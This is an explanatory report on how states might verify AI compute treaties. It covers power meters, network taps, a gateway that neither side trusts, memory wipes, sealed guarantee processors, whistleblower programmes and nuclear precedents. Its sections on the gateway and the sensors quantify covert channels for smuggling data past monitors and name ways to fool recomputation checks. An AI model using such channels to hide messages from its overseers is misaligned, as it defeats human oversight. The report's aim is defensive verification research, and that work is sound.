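A power meter gives the verifier a separate estimate of how much work the chips did, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one. The verifier can compare the reading with the power that the declared jobs should have needed. As an analog sensor, the meter measures a physical quantity instead of reading data, so it reveals much less about the developer's secrets than a copy of the data would.

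Suppose a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one draws 100. If the 300,000 unexplained chip-hours were idle, the ten thousand chips would use 4,860 megawatt-hours in the month. If the chips were busy throughout, they would use 5,040, which is less than 4 per cent more. To tell the two cases apart, the verifier would have to predict the power use of the reported jobs to within a few per cent, which is difficult because the power a job draws depends on how well its software keeps the chips busy. A meter on each rack would help, since it could reveal work on a supposedly idle rack, but the developer could spread the hidden work over all its racks.

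A power meter also can't distinguish a declared job from a secret one that draws the same power. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining sensors with recomputation, so that a developer who ran a different job would have to fabricate results that still match when the declared job is rerun. Forged training records have passed such checks before, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

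### Copying the traffic

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. On optical fibre, it can be a splitter, which contains no software and sends part of the light down a second fibre, slightly dimming the original signal. Copper cables don't allow this, so a tap has to receive the signal electronically and send it out again. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), expects copper taps to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.

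The data a tap can read depends on which cable it is attached to. The link to the outside world carries customers' prompts, the model's answers and instructions from staff. Links to storage carry training data and saved weights. Links between chips carry intermediate results of a computation, such as weight updates during training.

A data centre's link to the outside is the cheapest to monitor because it carries the least data. Cankaya estimates that monitoring it would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre itself. Taps on the internal optical links would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and would probably have to copy random samples instead of all the traffic. Other industries already use this technology. The German stock exchange, for example, uses programmable taps to record and timestamp its network traffic.

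The verifier uses this traffic to infer which jobs ran, and asks the developer to match every message to a declared job. The inference fails if data can bypass the tap, as it does when the tap sits between racks and chips in the same rack send each other data. It also fails if the developer can hide a second message inside a legitimate one.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed a gateway for the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

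1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's header that a sender can choose freely. Without this step, the developer could signal one bit by sending a message from port 5000 instead of port 5001.
2. The new values are random, and neither side controls them. The developer and the verifier each commit to a number, then reveal it, and the gateway combines the two.
3. The gateway holds each message briefly and sends it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries little information.
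4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. A splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives.
5. The developer stores the full traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer enters the matching data into a secure facility that repeats the computation.

The verifier's equipment computes the hashes, and the developer recomputes them to check that nothing else is leaving. The developer's equipment controls the timing of the hashes, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that they arrive unchanged. Each side has to trust only its own processors and some optical parts that both can inspect.

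Hashing alone wouldn't protect the developer if each message carried a single token, because the verifier could try all of the about 200,000 possible tokens in a typical model. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway but not built it. Their simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second. In their example, 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and the service wraps every token in about 200 bytes of text. That comes to 320,000 megabits per second, about 8,000 times what the simulation handled. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at 100,000 megabits per second, so a few gateways in parallel could probably keep up. Hard drives for a year of the developer's records would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues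 put at under 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

Hidden signals are a bigger problem than speed. The estimates for the first and last rows below assume a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity:

| Where the developer could hide data | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in the model's answers | 40 million bits per second | Make the answers exactly repeatable |
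| Order of messages to different customers | Potentially very high | Fix the order |
| Number of messages in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits per second on one link | Fix the number |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1,200 bits per day | Look for suspicious failure rates |

The figure in the first row comes from the tolerance that a verifier allows for rounding differences, which leaves the developer about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. Across 200,000 chips, that is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Deterministic inference software would remove most of this freedom, so verifiers have a strong reason to insist on it.

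Pretended failures could never leak a model's weights, because at 1,200 bits a day, or about 150 characters, a terabyte would take millions of years. But a page of text would take about two weeks, and if the hidden work were research, its conclusion might fit on a page.

The gateway makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop the work itself or limit what comes in. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that the developer has no other way to communicate with its machines. Radio signals, power lines and changes in temperature can carry data out of a building, so somebody has to guard and monitor the whole site. The estimates are for a service that answers outside customers, so they may not apply to a site that trains models.

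### Narrow cables and memory wipes

Scher and Thiergart suggested slow connections between groups of chips. The verifier measures the speed of the cables and infers from it that the groups can't be training one large model together.

If each rack is limited to exchanging 10 megabytes per second with everything outside it, a rack of 72 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, can easily send its answers. They need only about 0.6 megabytes per second at 4 bytes per token. With 200 bytes of packaging around every token, they would need about 29 megabytes per second, so the service would have to pack its messages more efficiently. Ordinary training needs to exchange a full update at every step, and for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, sending one update would take about 28 hours.

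Training methods that rarely communicate weaken this inference. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. With the same compression, an update for the trillion-weight model would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. If 30 steps took five minutes, training would be about ten times slower, which a determined state might accept. The real slowdown could be much larger, because Covenant-72B's training used only about 20 copies of the model, and a large data centre might need thousands. The limit would also interfere with legitimate services that send or receive video.

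Regular memory wipes would make slow, secret training harder by stopping a developer from carrying hidden work over from one month to the next. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how a machine can prove that it has erased everything. The verifier sends a short seed, which the machine uses to fill its memory with a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations.

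A machine that had kept other data in those locations would have to recompute the missing hashes, which it could not do within the time limit. In Amodo's set-up, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed, but recomputing a missing value would take at least 65,536.

The results were mixed. On a small Raspberry Pi computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached disk. Amodo estimated from experiments on a server with H200 chips that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Disks caused most of the delay, since a disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged less than 170. Without disks, the estimate fell to 43 minutes. Amodo corrected these figures after its first version left out part of the security requirement.

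A daily 43-minute wipe would take up about 3 per cent of the chips' time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes, so that a developer loses newly trained weights before it can upload them. Amodo's method is far too slow for that. Moving the disks out of the racks would help, but the machine would still have to fill its working memory.

### A second processor in a sealed box

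Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would bring the monitoring much closer to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which develops a concept by David Dalrymple, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a "guarantee processor" that can read all the data and instructions going in and out.

The guarantee processor could count a job's operations and combine the count with those from thousands of other boxes. It could then sign a statement that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. Because the processor does the analysis, the verifier would not have to analyse raw evidence later, as it would with a network tap.

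The device could also enforce rules. It could stop a training run at an agreed size, or stop the chip if the owner didn't install an approved update every three months. If someone tried to open the box, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Depending on the agreement, either the chip's owner or a group of states could have the power to change the rules.

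The weakness is that both sides have to trust the same processor and box. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let all parties monitor production. They are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. The June 2026 gateway paper is more pessimistic about shared processors, citing a survey of chip manufacturing that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For instance, a saboteur can alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing the visible layout, and a software update cannot repair the flaw.

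### Inspectors that raise false alarms

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tried to avoid shared processors altogether. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines many of these devices into a design for two rival states. Cankaya assumes that each state has the best hackers in the world and colludes with its own companies. The system should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

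Taps record hashes of the traffic, and the developer keeps the traffic itself. When the verifier chooses a sample, the developer loads it onto an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, and the verifier learns only a result in an agreed format.

These computers need fast chips to repeat AI computations, and the verifier may not trust any that are available. The design therefore gives the fast chip only the inputs, so that a sabotaged chip can't copy the output the developer claimed. A much simpler device that the verifier built then compares the chip's output with the claimed one.

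A treaty might also restrict how people use an approved model, for example by forbidding fraud or covert propaganda. Cankaya considers violations of such rules the hardest to detect, because the computation itself looks legitimate. The design checks for them with inspector agents, AI programs that read the sampled records and judge what the work was for.

Cankaya argues that random samples are enough to deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, because one discovery ruins the plan. People who commented on the draft objected that this works only if an alarm means cheating. If the agents examine 10,000 records a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, they raise ten false alarms a day, and a real violation would look like just another one. A cheater could wait until the verifier gets used to ignoring alarms.

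The draft acknowledges that a treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It calls for an agreed procedure that always determines whether a fault was an error or malicious, but doesn't describe the procedure. This is a serious gap for rules about how people use a model. It matters much less for a rule that a data centre may run only approved models, because software can check a model's hash against a list without any judgment.

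Another commenter thought the design too ambitious for now. Cloud companies already collect data on how their machines are running, and inspectors might be able to use it to distinguish training from inference well enough to decide where to look. This approach would be quicker to introduce, but it would not show what the work was for. Both approaches also miss chips in a secret data centre, so the verifier still needs a complete register.

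### The pilots of 2026

Baker and colleagues expect that owners will be able to bypass attached measuring devices until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilots and red-team tests. Interest in this work has grown. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The programme included recomputation and analog sensors.

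In Amodo Design's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, two companies describe the pilots they are building but give no results. Amodo is combining network taps with DiFR, the method that checks a model's choice of tokens, on a rack of H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on hashing network traffic. Because DiFR tolerates small rounding differences, the pilot may leave room for the kind of hidden signal that Cankaya and colleagues estimated. Amodo's memory-wipe measurements are more informative about the technology's progress, and the firm deserves credit for publishing the 24-hour figure and its own mistake.

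The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed in a research cluster, where it has attached instruments to racks of H100 servers. Lucid says a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. If the arrangement works as described, the results should be more convincing than those from a company's tests of its own devices, because Lucid can't quietly drop a test it expects to fail. A rival government would still want to know who paid the red team, and would probably want to send its own.

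## Verifying agreements between states

Governments checking on each other have a harder job than auditors or customers. A state can order its AI companies, cloud providers and chip suppliers to help it cheat, and no court can force it to admit inspectors. It can also build a secret data centre, where nobody has attached a power meter or network tap. Weapons inspectors have dealt with similar problems since the Cold War, and most proposals for AI treaties borrow from their methods.

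*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), an early report on the subject for the research centre CSET, mainly concerns military AI, such as weapons that choose their own targets. It defines AI verification as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with their treaty obligations. It also quotes a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if one side could detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

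An accurate check can still fail this test. Inspectors who came once a month might prove that a developer had finished a forbidden twelve-day training run, but only after the developer had copied the weights elsewhere.

### What the nuclear treaties did

The most detailed comparison with nuclear weapons comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, who studied three kinds of agreement:

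| Agreements | What states declare | How others check | Known record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons | The amount and location of all their nuclear material | International inspectors measure the material, install surveillance and investigate suspected secret sites | An older system repeatedly missed secret facilities; its stronger successor has no known major failure |
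| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on weapons | Under the stricter treaties, the number, type and location of the limited weapons | Satellites, inspections and radar that tracks missile tests | No known major failure under the stricter treaties |
| Bans on nuclear tests | Nothing comparable | Sensors, including a network of 300 stations, pick up sound waves and particles from explosions | No known major failure of the current network |

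Material accounting works much like checking a shop's stock. Suppose a plant starts the month with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 100 and ships 80. It should then have 520. If inspectors find 518, they have to decide whether the missing 2 kilograms are a measurement error or a theft.

Compute accounting uses the same idea for chip-hours. Inspectors who doubt a figure for uranium can weigh the uranium again, but they can't remeasure what a chip did in the past, so they have to rely on records made at the time.

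The record in the table is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it may leave out violations that nobody detected. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and those systems detected all of them.

The older system's failures are more instructive. Inspections concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite them. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now also looks for undeclared sites, often with tips from national intelligence agencies, and many states have signed agreements that make it politically easier to inspect suspicious sites.

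Baker concluded that checking large-scale AI training could be about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if governments prepared in two ways. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets. They should also start with a limited system that they could expand quickly, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. By his rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear sites.

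He also noted that states would probably tolerate less cost and disruption for AI, since it was a lower security priority in 2023.

Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has an equivalent method for detecting that an AI system will cause harm. Counting chips partly avoids this problem because chips are physical objects, but the count only shows how much computation a state can do. The nuclear precedents are therefore much more useful for a treaty that limits training runs than for one that forbids dangerous behaviour.

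### Three inspections or seven

Even with good instruments, governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. An August 2026 article in the defence publication War on the Rocks uses the test-ban talks of 1963 as its example. Seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so verifying a ban required inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

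Seismologists could not settle the matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year, and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit. A state that carried out one secret test would face a 4 per cent risk of discovery with three inspections and 10 per cent with seven. If it needed ten tests to develop a new weapon, the risk would be 37 per cent with three inspections and 68 per cent with seven. Whether 37 per cent is enough depends on how much a government fears discovery and how much damage an undetected weapon could do. Those are political judgments, and each extra visit also gives the inspectors another opportunity to spy.

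Plans to inspect a random sample of AI chips involve the same judgment. Shavit's example used a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run, but the mathematics also works for 50 or 99 per cent.

### From general ideas to designs

Proposals for AI treaties became more specific starting in 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) surveyed ways to check compliance. It left to later work the questions of how states should respond to a violation and how to build tamper-proof hardware that protects privacy.

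Scher and Thiergart organised their report of the same year around three things a government might want to verify: where a rival's AI chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether a test result comes from the genuine model. They thought most technical methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace them. For instance, inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras. Governments that want an agreement soon may therefore have to let more inspectors in.

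*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that building a scalable system for checking highly sensitive computations might take a few years of intense effort.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The limits on research would probably be the hardest part to verify, because research into new ideas needs very few chips.

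### Four ways to cheat

The most complete plan so far is a 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, which has not been formally peer reviewed. They reviewed earlier proposals and interviewed 18 experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. The plan covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

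The plan starts with declarations, as the nuclear treaties do. Each organisation would confidentially report which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. A verifier then has to establish that the declared uses follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. Each of these tasks has two parts, which makes four subgoals. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP unless the model passes a safety test:

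| What the verifier has to establish | The cheating it would catch |
|---|---|
| Declared computations happened as described | A developer reports a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP that really used more than 10^25 |
| Declared computations follow the rules | A developer openly reports a run above the limit and hopes nobody notices that the model never passed the test |
| Known data centres did nothing else | A developer does a second run in the same building and leaves it out |
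| No large data centre or scattered collection of chips is missing from the declarations | A state trains the model at a secret site |

If the verifier can establish all four, no large violation is possible. But a state that cheats only has to get past the weakest check. Suppose a verifier would catch each of the first three kinds of cheating 90 per cent of the time, but a secret site only 30 per cent of the time. A state that knew this would build a secret site, so the chance of catching it would be 30 per cent. Better checks at the known data centres wouldn't raise that chance. A state could also combine several violations, each too small to count as large-scale. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check lower than the limit for the whole agreement, for example at half.

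### Six layers

To make each check harder to evade, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that, if it worked fully, could cover all four subgoals by itself. Three of the layers are technical and three depend on people:

| Layer | What it could do about a secret data centre | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Make chips stop working without a licence | Current chips are probably too easy to hack, and owners might have to replace them |
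| Network taps | Put servers in tamper-proof boxes that need a licence | The best versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | Follow chips from the factory until someone destroys them | Sensors leave a margin of error, and some of the methods don't exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let builders, suppliers and staff report the site | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
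| Interviews with staff | Reveal contradictions in people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Find the site with spies, intercepted messages or hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The middle column omits logs and sensors at known data centres because they cannot detect undeclared chips. The technical layers can deal with a secret site only by disabling its chips or by tracking them before they arrive.

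Several layers of verification would be more likely to find a secret site than one layer. If three methods each had a 50 per cent chance of finding the site, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. But independence is a strong assumption, because a state could weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign spies all at once by telling only a few trusted people about the site.

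Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified, but they do not claim this proves the system would work. They expect that states could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on open problems. These include identifying the code and weights on a chip even when the owner has disguised them, working out from the data passing between chips whether the chips ran only the declared job, and building small computing centres that both sides can secure.

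Little money had gone into these problems. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for tamper-proof devices attached to chips, and a programme announced in 2025 that expected to spend $2 million to $10 million on verification and other hardware mechanisms. They estimate that replacing four million H100s that turned out to have a security flaw would cost $120 billion.

An article on the legal website Lawfare is more optimistic about existing technology, arguing that the confidential computing features in current chips are "probably enough to get us started" and that a pilot by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined could be used at scale today. That may well be right for a company that wants to cooperate with its own government, but not for a state that controls the building where the chips are housed.

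### Checks that depend on people

Whistleblowing, interviews and espionage require little or no new technology, so governments could use them at short notice. They work because a large AI project involves many people, which makes it hard to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, while Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 18 per cent. A government planning to cheat would therefore involve as few people as possible. It would also choose loyal people and watch them closely, which would make each of them less likely to report the violation.

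Baker and colleagues designed a whistleblower programme meant to work even if a state tries to silence its employees. Employees in relevant jobs would regularly visit a building that the verifier guards, perhaps close to their own office. Secure messaging isn't enough, because the state may have put cameras in the room or spyware on the computer. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could identify an informer by a long stay.

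In the building, each employee would read the employer's declarations about their own work and confirm or dispute them. A representative from each side would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. This could expose cheating even when the employee doesn't know that a violation has taken place. For example, an engineer might read that her project used 2,000 chips and remember that it used 6,000.

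The employer could send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the visitors against published research and social media, and test whether they know what someone in their job should know. The employees who did come could also report the deception.

Rewards might encourage informers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information leads to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also give people a reason to invent accusations, so the verifier would pay only when other evidence confirmed the report. An informer might need asylum as well as money.

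An honest government would benefit from such a programme too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes whistleblower protections as a way for employees to attest credibly to their employers' claims, which includes confirming true ones. But the government would have to send its engineers to confidential meetings with a rival's officials. It may fear that the engineers will give away secrets or accept a job offer, even if both sides have agreed on which questions the officials may ask.

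Interviews are meant to get information from people who don't intend to reveal any. If a project's managers have agreed on a false story, their answers to separate questions about dates, colleagues and equipment may be inconsistent. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation, and they have often alerted the IAEA to violations. Countries without strong agencies could rely on countries that have them. In an agreement between the United States and China, a smaller country might reasonably expect each to watch the other closely. But an agency may have to keep its evidence secret to protect its source, and other countries would then have to trust its claims without being able to check them.

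All three methods will become less effective if AI systems take over the work of researchers and engineers, because fewer people will know what a project is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this training, but the people it needed to do so might reveal it. People will probably also keep building, guarding and repairing data centres for some time.

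### Finding a secret data centre

Larger sites are easier to find. At 700 watts each, ten thousand H100s need 7 megawatts, plus power for cooling. A factory can use that much, so electricity demand alone would not reveal the site. Distributed training would make the search harder because each site would be smaller.

This is why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. But a register that starts at the factory misses chips that a state bought or smuggled before the agreement, so a search may still be necessary.

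Infrared satellite images may also show the heat from a large site, and the customer records of companies that supply cooling and power equipment can provide more clues. At sites that a state has declared, inspectors could follow the IAEA practice of checking a building's design during construction, so that nobody adds a hidden room full of chips.

Baker and colleagues consider each of these clues easy to evade on its own, but evading one may increase the risk of being caught through another. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it under water, but few companies know how to do that, so the state might have to involve people who could later report it. Building the data centre underground or disguising it as another kind of facility requires less unusual expertise, but still raises the cost and the number of people who know.

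An AI treaty would need to give inspectors the right to follow up clues at sites its members have not declared. Iraq's secret programme showed the danger of a system designed around declared sites. Members would also need to agree on how to handle unclear evidence, a question that Cankaya's design for two rival states left open. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question, and finally impose partial penalties. These steps give a state that made an honest mistake several chances to clear itself, but they also give a cheating state time to finish a twelve-day training run.

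### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in Lamberth and Scharre (2023), explain why arms control is so difficult. A state has to be open enough to show that it is complying, but the same openness may reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in an arms race or a war.

The article in War on the Rocks argues that AI makes this problem worse. It gives the example of a hypothetical agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below that size, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites work for the military.

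This problem is more serious when the forbidden activity takes place alongside permitted ones. A missile silo is easy to see and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. AI data centres have features of both, since they are large and visible, but the same chips may do permitted research, serve customers and analyse intelligence.

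The article mainly argues that solving one problem can worsen another. If a verifier demands more evidence, it also learns more secrets. If the other side limits the evidence to protect its secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand still more evidence. AI tools that are better at spotting violations are also better at extracting secrets from the same data. A government must also consider what a rival could learn from today's records with AI systems ten years from now.

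It proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that evidence of compliance should be technically separate from everything else and the inspected state should be able to check what the verifier collected and kept. Several existing designs attempt this by giving the verifier only hashes and, from a sealed computing centre, a pass or a fail. If this worked as intended, it would resolve most of the worry about stolen weights and code. Better AI tools would not help the verifier learn much more, because a pass or a fail contains almost nothing to analyse.

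If the sealed centre gave a separate result for each training run, it would still reveal how often a laboratory trains a model. It could avoid this by giving one result for all runs on a fixed date each month, though this would delay the discovery of violations. The number and location of a country's chips are harder to conceal, because inspectors need a register to sample from. Baker thinks governments could accept disclosing them, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

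The nuclear record is reasonable evidence against the stronger form of the objection, because the treaties with the most intrusive inspections came into force. But missiles are easier to separate from civilian work than AI chips are, and nobody has shown that filterability holds up against a state's best hackers, a claim the article itself calls "conjecture".

No verification design can give states a shared interest in an agreement. If a government expects a small lead in AI to become permanent, it has no reason to warn its rival of what it is doing, however well the monitoring protects its secrets.

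### Restricting what chips can do

Governments could avoid much of this exposure by limiting what chips can do, so that nobody has to monitor how they were used. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed "inference-only" chips among the technologies whose development had to start early. Such a chip could run a finished model but not train one.

An extreme version of an inference-only chip would have one model's weights built permanently into the hardware. It could answer customers' questions but couldn't be used for training, because nothing could change the weights. Inspectors would have to confirm the chip's design and check samples for tampering, but they wouldn't need to see prompts, answers or logs. The owner would have to buy new chips for every new model. A chip that could load different weights would be far more practical, but its designers would have to find another way to make training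 very slow.

Inference-only chips would suit an agreement that limits the size of training runs. They would do much less to slow automated AI research, which worried the people who signed the 2026 letter, because AI agents use inference to write code and plan experiments. These chips could also generate the answers used in reinforcement learning on ordinary chips elsewhere. The verifier would still have to account for all the ordinary chips already in use and trust that the manufacturer had not left a hidden way to restore the missing functions.

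Licensed chips are more flexible. In one version that Baker and colleagues discuss, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed message confirming that its owner is complying. A secret data centre would soon become useless because nobody would send it these messages. But whoever signs them could switch off another country's AI industry. To prevent this, the agreement could require several parties to approve any shutdown, or each state could issue its own licences from a small set of chips that the verifier watches. In the second case, the verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one. Either way, the licensing mechanism has to resist an owner who can take the chip apart, which Baker and colleagues expect to be very difficult.

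### American and Chinese proposals in 2026

In November 2026, American, Chinese and British researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the United States and China might verify AI commitments. It discusses three approaches that the researchers regard as complementary, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These seem to correspond roughly to inspections and audits, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring of chips and data centres. The researchers caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The list is less detailed than the six layers, but it matters that Chinese and American researchers could agree on it.

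Some Chinese experts have independently argued for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, supports proofs that would reveal neither a model's weights nor its data.

Joint research could also build trust in the equipment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A similar exercise for AI could use an old model and a few racks of chips, which would expose few secrets if something went wrong. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify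 them.

At their summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping apparently agreed to a much simpler first step, a channel for their governments to report AI incidents to each other. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary from October, expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. They point out that AI companies in both countries don't provide the information that even this channel would need. No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has stricter rules, but it divides supervision among several ministries and agencies, with no central body for AI safety. Both governments would therefore have to learn more about their own companies before they could make the kind of declarations that nuclear inspections begin with.
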